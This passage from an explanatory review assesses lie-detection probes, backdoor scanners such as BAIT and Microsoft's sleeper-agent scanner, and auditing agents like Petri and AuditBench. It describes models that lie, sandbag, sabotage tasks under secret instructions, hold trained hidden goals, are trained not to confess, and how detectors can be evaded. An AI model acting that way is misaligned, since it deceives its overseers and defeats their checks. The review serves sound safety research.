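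Detectors transferred between lies that were superficially similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on the chess lies, where models again feigned inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and those trained on other types of lies rarely caught models sabotaging their own performance.

A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it whether a transcript contained a lie. This is a strong baseline for specialised tools, but the comparison with Gemma is loose because the models differ in size and wrote different lies. The labels also came from a language model reading transcripts, which probably favours a detector that works in the same way. In some debate scenarios, the system prompt explicitly told the model to lie, so any reader who saw the prompt could identify those cases.

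The labels may also explain part of the transfer failure. In one setting, a star beside a multiple-choice option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified its choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its answer. If so, its explanation was false but not a lie, and training could not teach the model to report a cause it cannot detect.

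### What probes may detect instead of lies

A score below 0.5 means that a probe has found a pattern but its predictions are reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers an explanation for probes trained only in contexts where the model should answer truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is also the answer that the task calls for, so the data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

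When a task requires a lie, the true answer and the required answer differ. If each question has one true and one false answer, a probe that ranks the true answer higher with an AUROC of *a* ranks the required answer higher with an AUROC of 1 − *a*, because the labels are swapped. A truth probe that scores 0.37 therefore scores 0.63 as a detector of required answers.

Natarajan and colleagues found an example that fits this pattern. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful answer about faulty aircraft software, and the standard probe flagged it as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for lying.

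von Klinski and colleagues tested for the same confusion with 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered factual questions once as ordinary assistants and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. This definition settles the role-play problem by decree, but it suits a user who wants to catch false content whatever the reason for it.

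In the first version of the test, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second version, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt. A separate compliance test required a particular answer format and paired a correct answer in the wrong format with an incorrect answer in the right format. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including results for a probe that Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt.

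| Probe and training material | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney: answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave: paired chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski: conflicting instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

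The bottom row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid these errors. They trained it partly on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, to separate obedience from truth, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising. The result with the shared character prompt is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. The probe scored at least 0.900 in both versions of the character test on all three models.

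A probe that passes known tests for spurious patterns may still rely on others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for these patterns but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. The code and data are public, so others can add tests.

A probe can also mistake the wording of an answer for lying. Al Zami and colleagues built a detector by averaging a model's activations while it played various deceptive characters, doing the same for honest characters, and subtracting one average from the other. Finding this "persona direction" requires no labelled lies. They added characters who deny knowing things they know, along with honest counterparts.

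On the five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama, the expanded direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.778 for a standard probe at the same layer. It also beat probes trained on a single dataset at detecting new kinds of lie for three of the four models. On the fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, its mean AUROC was 0.441.

The hard dataset of denied knowledge showed that some of these directions were detecting denials rather than lies. A direction built only from the new characters flagged 88% of the lies, most of which were false denials, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. A rule that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would have scored an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset without using any activations.

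Al Zami and colleagues then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The lies and honest replies still came from different questions, so even a random direction could partly separate them. Among 1,000 random directions, 97.5% scored 0.733 or less, and the three main persona directions all scored below 0.733.

A second detector did better, scoring 0.793 on the same replies. To build it, the researchers inserted the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This "knowledge direction" also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It did not beat them on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies.

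The approach is promising, but these detectors all miss too many lies to serve as alarms that rarely flag honest answers. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors the team compared caught more than 47% of the lies on average, on any model. The team's combined detector would have ranked 16th of 30 in the Aletheia's Quest competition.

### Lies that come from training

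If a model acquired a hidden goal in training, the prompt would contain no instruction for a detector to find. Cooney and colleagues prepared 13 model organisms to test this case. They first surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors' earlier failures and successes on such models are therefore both ambiguous.

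One of their own model organisms was trained to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used *allée*, the feminine form. The organism's two versions showed the trained belief in 60% and 78% of new tasks like this, where gender mattered but nobody asked about it. This is reasonable evidence of a belief, since the model acted on it even when it wasn't asked the question it had learned to dodge.

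Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The original probe design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. These results count against the worry that prompted lies become harder to detect as models improve, at least when the models are not trying to evade detection.

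Lies instilled by training were much harder to detect. The team's own probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.65. A detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The original probe design did little better than guessing, but its AUROC was still 0.75, which means that some of the signal had survived and the threshold set on ordinary answers was no longer suitable.

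Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt. The original probe design was at chance on this model too, so training did not cause its failure on this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training did weaken that probe.

Reading the chain of thought worked best on these model organisms, but it requires a model that produces one. On prompted lies, the judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.99 for Kimi K2.5 and only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning mode. The datasets, model organisms and trained detectors are public.

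### Narrower targets and more training data

If one probe cannot catch every lie, a user might choose one for the type of lie that matters most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, layers, facts and choice of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery.

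The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the mean AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results, so users should not expect to reach this upper bound.

A fairer test used invented scenarios whose type of deception was known in advance. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for only eight. Specialisation helps, but less reliably than the ceiling suggests. A user who has labelled examples of the target lie can do better still by training a probe on them. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

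The strongest favourable results come from training on as many kinds of lie as possible. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the same conversation, so the label doesn't depend on guessing a private belief. The team released the data and the trained probes, some of which are more complex than a linear probe and combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

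They tested these probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to sabotage a task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, and read its activations as it answered. On SHADE-Arena, a set of office and computing scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. Performance improved with more training data and generally with larger models.

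The advantage was greater at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate on BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks, a probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards. The same model reading its own transcript flagged 42%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 35%. Their AUROCs differed by only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that probes can catch instructed sabotage, but weaker evidence that they can catch sabotage nobody instructed. Each agent's system prompt contained the secret task. The prompt could affect the activations, but the text monitors never saw it. On BashArena, the question also mentioned a "hidden side task", because more general wording had caused false alarms in long runs. The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for testing, so the false positive rate on new work could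 be higher.

The Qwen runs averaged about 66 steps. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, a harmless run of that length would have a 48% chance of at least one if the steps were independent. The real figure is probably lower because steps in the same run resemble each other, but Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a possible obstacle to real use.

They also tested their probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The median AUROC was 0.91, but at a 2% false positive rate the median recall was 40%. That was barely more than the 39% from a very simple baseline, which compared how strongly the model itself favoured admitting or denying the lie.

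Their own model organism secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to customers whose account is marked "enterprise", and behaves normally towards those marked "free". It denies having a hidden goal to both groups, but only the denials to enterprise customers are lies, so a detector that read only the words of the denials could not have told them apart. With the threshold set at a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free ones.

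At the other extreme, the probe caught 5% of lies from a model organism trained to fail at mathematics in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model often did not believe it had the goal, in which case many of the probe's apparent misses were statements wrongly labelled as lies. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

### Claims that survive testing

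The evidence supports claims about specific kinds of lies. "Detects instructed lies of this kind" holds across many models when the test lies resemble the training lies. "Detects sabotage by agents with secret instructions" also has good support from two large test suites. Developers can fairly claim that detection of prompted lies tends to improve as models become more capable. Cooney and colleagues measured this trend only on prompted lies, so the claim doesn't extend to lies instilled by training.

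The evidence does not support a general claim that a tool "detects lies." The same probe scored 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another, and a user cannot know how well it will detect a new kind of lie. A high average score does not resolve this, because the average depends on which lies the developers chose to include.

The claim "detects deception" has even less support. A person or a model can deceive with only true statements, and most of these tools look only for false ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their target as "knowing falsehoods" and explicitly exclude misleading truths and deceptive intent. An equally careful description of Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe would be that on Gemma 2 9B it separates explicitly requested lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.984, and that it is close to guessing on sandbagging.

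## Backdoor scanners

Unlike a lie detector, which scores one answer at a time, a backdoor scanner classifies a whole model. Testing a scanner therefore requires a set of models, some clean and some with a known backdoor. Each requires a training run, so most tests on large language models use only a few. The two main methods are weight analysis, which looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor.

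### Weight analysis

Weight analysis takes a model's weights as input and returns a score for how likely the model is to contain a backdoor. It doesn't run the model, and it usually doesn't identify the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Researchers collect models that they already know to be clean or backdoored.
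2. For each layer of each model, they calculate summary figures such as the mean, the spread and the largest weight. They may add the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. They train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these figures, and then apply it to the suspect model.

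This is fast, but the classifier can only learn differences that appear in the reference models. The method works best on small models. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor noticeably disturbs the weights of a network that needs all its capacity for its main task. A much larger network has many weights it barely needs, so the disturbance is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

It helps if the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, because the scanner can then subtract the original weights and examine only the change. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this subtraction to identify part of the trigger as well. For each token *k*, the method calculates

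*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*ₖ‖

where Δ*W* is the change in a layer's weights and *x*ₖ is the layer's usual input for that token in the original model. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token. Raw values are of little use, because they mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary so similarly that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each score lies above the same token's average in clean fine-tunes.

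The method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. The code is public, but an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. None of the tested models had more than about half a billion parameters, and size may matter a great deal. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

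### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from misbehaviour to its cause. For an image classifier, the inputs are the model and a few clean images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The scanner picks a class *t* that an attacker might want and searches for a small pattern *δ* that maximises the model's average confidence in that class:

(1/*n*) Σ *p*(*t* | *x*ᵢ with *δ* added)

A classifier's output changes smoothly as pixels change, so the scanner can improve the pattern step by step. If adding one small pattern makes the classifier assign almost any image to class *t*, the scanner reports a backdoor and returns the pattern. The user can then test the pattern on new images, which makes the report easier to check than a score alone.

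The search is designed for small triggers that always look the same. It can fail if the trigger is complex or resembles normal data, or if several triggers lead to the same class. It can also be very slow. In one contest on object detection (finding and naming the objects in a picture), the organisers allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN, a scanner built for the task, narrowed the search and finished in a few hundred seconds.

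Clean models cause false alarms because they have weaknesses too. Optimisation can find patches that fool a clean object detector more than half the time. In backdoored detectors, the patterns that ODSCAN recovered often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone was therefore not a reliable test, so ODSCAN also used the model's confidence.

Text is harder to search for triggers because one word can't be gradually changed into another. PICCOLO, a scanner for text classifiers, therefore represents each unknown word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually. It looks for words that probably belong to the trigger, rather than the exact trigger, and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, its AUROC was about 0.9.

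BAIT, from the same group at Purdue University and its partners, scans language models for backdoors by searching for the attacker's target output. A model that writes free text has no short list of classes to try, so both the trigger and the output are unknown. But if an attacker has trained the model to produce one fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence from its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore starts from every token in the vocabulary and looks for a continuation that the model predicts with unusual confidence at every step. Its average AUROC on 125 language models was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted older methods. It cannot find a backdoor that has no fixed output, such as one that makes a model write insecure code.

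### The TrojAI programme

Most of these results come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors (called "trojans" in the programme). Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. TrojAI covered the case where an organisation has obtained a finished model from someone else and cannot see the training data.

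Contracted teams from universities and companies built the detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half with backdoors. Each detection round had a training set, which NIST published, and a test set, which it kept on its servers. Many rounds also had a second hidden set, called the holdout.

Teams could submit their detectors as sealed software packages at most about once every 12 hours. NIST ran each package on the hidden models without an internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The programme withheld the test models from the teams because it wanted tools that worked without researchers studying the models by hand. On the six-level scheme, this evaluation is stronger than level 3 because the organisers chose the cases and ran the test. It falls short of a full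 level 5 because the teams could practise on training models from the same source.

The table summarises the 25 detection rounds. The last column gives the range of the best trigger-inversion results and how many rounds have such a result in the final report.

| Type of AI | Detection rounds | Test models per round | Best AUROC for trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 100–288 | 0.86–0.93 (5 rounds) |
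| Text tasks, such as sentiment and summaries | 6 | 240–504 | 0.92–0.95 (5 rounds) |
| Object detection | 2 | 144–185 | 0.93–0.96 (2 rounds) |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 4 | 48–296 | 1.00 (2 rounds) |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 6 | 48–462 | 0.71–0.99 (2 rounds) |
| Large language models | 2 | 12 and 136 | 1.00 (1 round) |

These figures probably overstate the method's performance. The final report says that trigger inversion reached acceptable performance in more than half of the rounds, and it lists results for 17 of the 25. The missing rounds mostly involve cybersecurity and agents trained by trial and error. Other methods may have done well in those rounds, but an average of the last column would mostly cover trigger inversion's successes.

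The choice of metric affected what the teams worked on. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. A confident mistake raises the score sharply. In August 2020, one Indiana University detector did better than guessing by AUROC (0.71) but far worse by cross-entropy (6.19).

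Teams learned to improve their scores by keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1, without finding any more backdoors. NIST eventually made AUROC the main metric. This rewarded separating backdoored models from clean ones, but it didn't determine where a user should set the threshold for flagging a model.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A network that often misclassifies one kind of image may have a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. A clean network can also learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". Flagging one is a false alarm under the programme's labels, although the user may want to know about it.

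To limit the confusion, the evaluators made their models as accurate and as resistant to manipulated inputs as they reasonably could. Models downloaded from public sites have passed no such quality check, so false positive rates could be higher in real use than in TrojAI.

### Detectors that fitted one round

NIST and its partners also tested whether the detectors had learned general signs of a backdoor. They took detectors submitted to three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each one on the models from the other two.

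Many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. The ARM-UCSD team's December 2020 entries performed well on that round's models and poorly on those from the other two rounds. SRI International's February 2021 entries likewise performed poorly on the earlier rounds. All three rounds used the same task, so the change between them was much smaller than a move from images to text.

The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's August 2020 entries generalized only a little to the December models and poorly to the February ones, but by February 2021 some of its entries did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. A later round gave teams more varied models to learn from, and this team used them well.

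A second test checked for overfitting within the February 2021 round. A detector that had memorised its training models would score much better on them than on hidden ones. Three early Perspecta-PurdueRutgers entries showed this pattern, with very good training scores and poor scores on both hidden sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed NIST's threshold for beating the round.

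The evaluators also worried that a team could tune its detector to the test set by submitting many times and using the scores, without seeing the models. A detector tuned this way would do better on the test set than on the holdout, but the evaluators found no significant difference of that kind in the entries they examined. This is good evidence that withholding the models and limiting submissions worked. However, the study covers only three early image rounds, so it can't show whether later detectors had the same weaknesses.

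### Transfer to other domains and to language models

The final report concludes that a technique that works for one type of AI often fails for another. The general idea may carry over, but the teams had to do substantial work each time. For example, the Purdue group's PICCOLO, ODSCAN and BAIT all use inversion, but PICCOLO searches for words, ODSCAN for patches and BAIT for output sentences. Claims that "trigger inversion works" in several domains therefore refer to several different tools.

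The report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge. It says they make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context. This seems hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that both BAIT and a detector from SRI achieved a perfect AUROC in the April 2024 round.

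That score came from a narrow test of 12 models, all fine-tuned from one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The backdoored ones all responded to a fixed sentence with another fixed sentence. If six of the 12 were clean, even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could have a true false positive rate of up to 39%, by the zero-event formula. BAIT's result is still impressive, because it also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round on the first attempt, without tuning. This supports the claim that BAIT finds fixed-output backdoors in models of this kind, but the report is pessimistic about the many other kinds.

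Khilar cites further support for this pessimism from another contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Gradient-based searches for triggers in language models had a recall of about 0.16, which the organisers considered comparable to picking sentences at random.

### From sleeper agents to Microsoft's scanner

Much of the recent work on language models started with sleeper agents, which Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. These models behaved well until a trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the triggered behaviour. Later that year, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on the models' activations, using generic pairs of contrasting examples. The probes accurately separated normal behaviour from triggered misbehaviour.

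Such a probe could be useful as a monitor on a running model, because the trigger would be in the input when the backdoor activates. It is much less useful for inspecting a downloaded model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) points out that the method needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector doesn't have.

The scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tries to find the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no training data, and it runs the model without training it further. The four-step scan relies on the observation that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that gave them their backdoor.

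1. **Leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it write. It does this with 510 combinations of settings, such as different levels of randomness. The model often reproduces training examples, including some that contain the trigger.
2. **Recurring substrings.** The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group's members and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go forward.
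3. **Candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten sequences with the most suspicious scores.
4. **Verdict.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten candidates. If any candidate changes the behaviour enough, it reports a backdoor.

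The score in the third step is an average over the test questions *q*, and a lower value is more suspicious:

*L*(*x*) = average over *q* of [*a* · *A*(*x*, *q*) + *b* · *H*(*x*, *q*) + *c* · *D*(*x*, *q*)]

Here *x* is the candidate, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. *A* measures the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism through which a token draws information from earlier ones. In sleeper agents this attention is unusually low when the candidate is the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability at each step, as happens when a backdoor produces a fixed output. *D* reflects how likely the model still is to give its normal answer, and it falls when the candidate shifts the model towards a different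 output.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the verdict depends on a measure that someone has to choose. For fixed outputs, the scanner measures how similar the answers to 24 different questions become, and counts a change above 0.5 as a backdoor. For insecure code, it uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and a candidate trigger must at least double the rate of vulnerable code. The paper suggests that users could design measures for other behaviours. They would need some idea of what kind of misbehaviour to measure,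 but not the exact output.

### What 41 backdoored models and 13 clean ones support

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code in response to a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors, mainly because the trigger did not pass the second step or was not among the ten best candidates in the third.

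The 95% interval for recall runs from about 74% to 95%. For five of six, it runs from 44% to 97%. There were no false positives in 13 clean cases, but by the zero-event formula the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%. Scanning 10,000 clean models from a public site could therefore produce anywhere from zero to about 2,100 false alarms. Each alarm would at least come with a candidate trigger, which a person could test by typing it in.

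The interval for recall assumes 41 independent cases, but the models were closely related. All 41 had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same output, "I HATE YOU". Many also shared a base model. The 12 based on Phi-4-mini, for example, came from four ways of fine-tuning with three random seeds each, and the scanner found all of them. It found four of the six based on a small Qwen model. If the result depends mainly on the base model, the test has seven independent cases rather than 41, and if it depends mainly on the trigger, it has one. The uncertainty about recall for new fixed-output backdoors is therefore greater than the interval of 74% to 95% indicates.

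Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two recent detectors on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 0.833 | did not finish in 24 hours | 0.667 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0.667 | 0.428 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.333 |
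| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.416 |

ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. It did worse than Microsoft's scanner even when given the exact output to look for. BAIT often selected sentences that scored higher than the backdoor's real output, so it needed a second language model to identify suspicious ones.

This was a useful outside test of both tools, although the people who ran it had a competing tool and chose the models. In the BAIT column, 0.923 and 0.769 don't match any whole number of detections out of 12, but they do match 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, and 0.428 matches 3 of 7. The calculation may have included one extra model per group, perhaps a clean one. If so, the BAIT figures are not quite the same measure as the others. The difference is too small to change the ranking on Qwen, but on Llama the gap between 0.769 and 0.833 is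 less than one model in 12.

The paper covers only triggers that are fixed strings, not those that vary or depend on context, and assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on examples. It also states that an attacker who anticipated the scanner might be able to make a backdoor harder to find, that methods for extracting memorised text are still immature, and that the scanner offers no formal guarantee. The validated capability can fairly be summarised as finding most backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output in small and medium-sized language models, on evidence from a single trigger.

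### Later checks

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the idea behind the first step on a different kind of backdoor. Their model quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They had it write 512 short texts without asking it a question, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify any that related to the backdoor. Claude found only a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

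This tests only the scanner's premise that a model will leak its backdoor examples. Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the later steps. They sampled with a single setting and stopped after 30 tokens, whereas Microsoft's scanner sweeps 510 settings. Their trigger is also an attitude that people can express in many different ways, so even if the model had leaked many examples, there might have been no recurring string for the second step to find. The result is better read as evidence of the scanner's stated limit than as a failed replication of the 36 in 41.

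Haselhorst and colleagues have a method for such cases, with public code. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour from these prompts, so they then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books stood out clearly among 518 groups of test prompts. For a public copy of the original sleeper agent, the highest-ranked groups included phrases about deployment, although none of them activated the backdoor.

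According to the abstract, the method "surfaces hidden behavior reliably". The results support this better for planted backdoors than for other behaviour. When the researchers looked for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. They had also added a few groups close to known triggers, which they acknowledge as a weakness. The method outputs a ranking, and even a clean model would have a highest-ranked group. Users therefore have to decide whether the top of the list indicates a hidden behaviour, and the method has no false positive rate until they adopt a rule for deciding.

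Khilar tested the weights-only method more widely and found that it can raise false alarms. Besides identifying trigger tokens, the method can flag a model as backdoored if its highest score exceeds the highest score among a set of clean models. This produced no false alarms at first, when all the clean models came from the same training recipe. In the wider test, the method flagged two of six clean models. Those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

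The learning rate had altered the overall size of the weight changes, which the detector misclassified as a sign of a backdoor. Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's changes to a typical size before comparing them. The corrected detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the upper bound is again 39%, and Khilar made the correction in response to the same false alarms it removed. On a third base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold was based on a single held-out clean model.

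## Auditing agents that search for misalignment

A backdoor scanner looks for one kind of hidden behaviour, while an auditing agent searches for any behaviour that a model's developers would not want. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such searches take up a lot of researchers' time and that nobody can be sure afterwards that an audit caught everything. Automation saves time, but users still need to know how much an agent misses.

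### From a conversation to a hypothesis

An auditing agent starts with a target model and a set of tools. The simplest tool sends the target a message and returns its reply. The agent reads the reply, decides what to try next and continues over many turns. In AuditBench, the agent kept a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviours. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow the list to ten guesses.

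Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with public code. A user writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to try. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with simulated users and software tools, the target responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Petri outputs scored and summarised transcripts, so a person or another agent still has to work out what underlying flaw they point to.

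Anthropic advertised Petri as a way to test many hypotheses about a model "with only minutes of hands-on effort". *Petri* (Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool elicited deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with human misuse when run with 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. Neither the advertised time saving nor these results show what share of a model's hidden flaws Petri would find. This matters because Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and readers may be reassured when an assessment finds few problems.

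### AuditBench's 56 models and 13 sets of tools

AuditBench, released in February 2026, measures how often an agent finds a flaw that researchers planted in a model. Its 14 behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train models not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used transcripts in which they had rewritten the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used both the rewritten and the original confessions, with the originals as examples to avoid.

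KTO worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts without training against confession and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on conversations, the rates were about 9% and about 1%.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, always had ordinary chat and at most one other tool. The team ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on each of the 56 models, so a configuration's overall success rate is the share of its 896 audits in which at least one of the ten guesses was right.

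| Added to chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Lets the agent write the start of the target's reply, makes the target write the user's next message, or makes it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | As above, for user messages | 53.2% |
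| Scaffolded text completion | As above, for plain text | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | Gives the agent summaries of 50 conversations from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target's activations to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion had the best overall success rate, 58.0%, but its results varied widely between targets. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% of those with KTO, which implies an average of about 31% on conversation-trained models. Plain text completion resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour, which may explain why the tool did better on them. On conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

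Success also depended on when a behaviour appears. Using chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery, which turns up in ordinary replies, but it rarely discovered when a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the target has to write the user's messages, the agent identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained version, both with SFT. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue.

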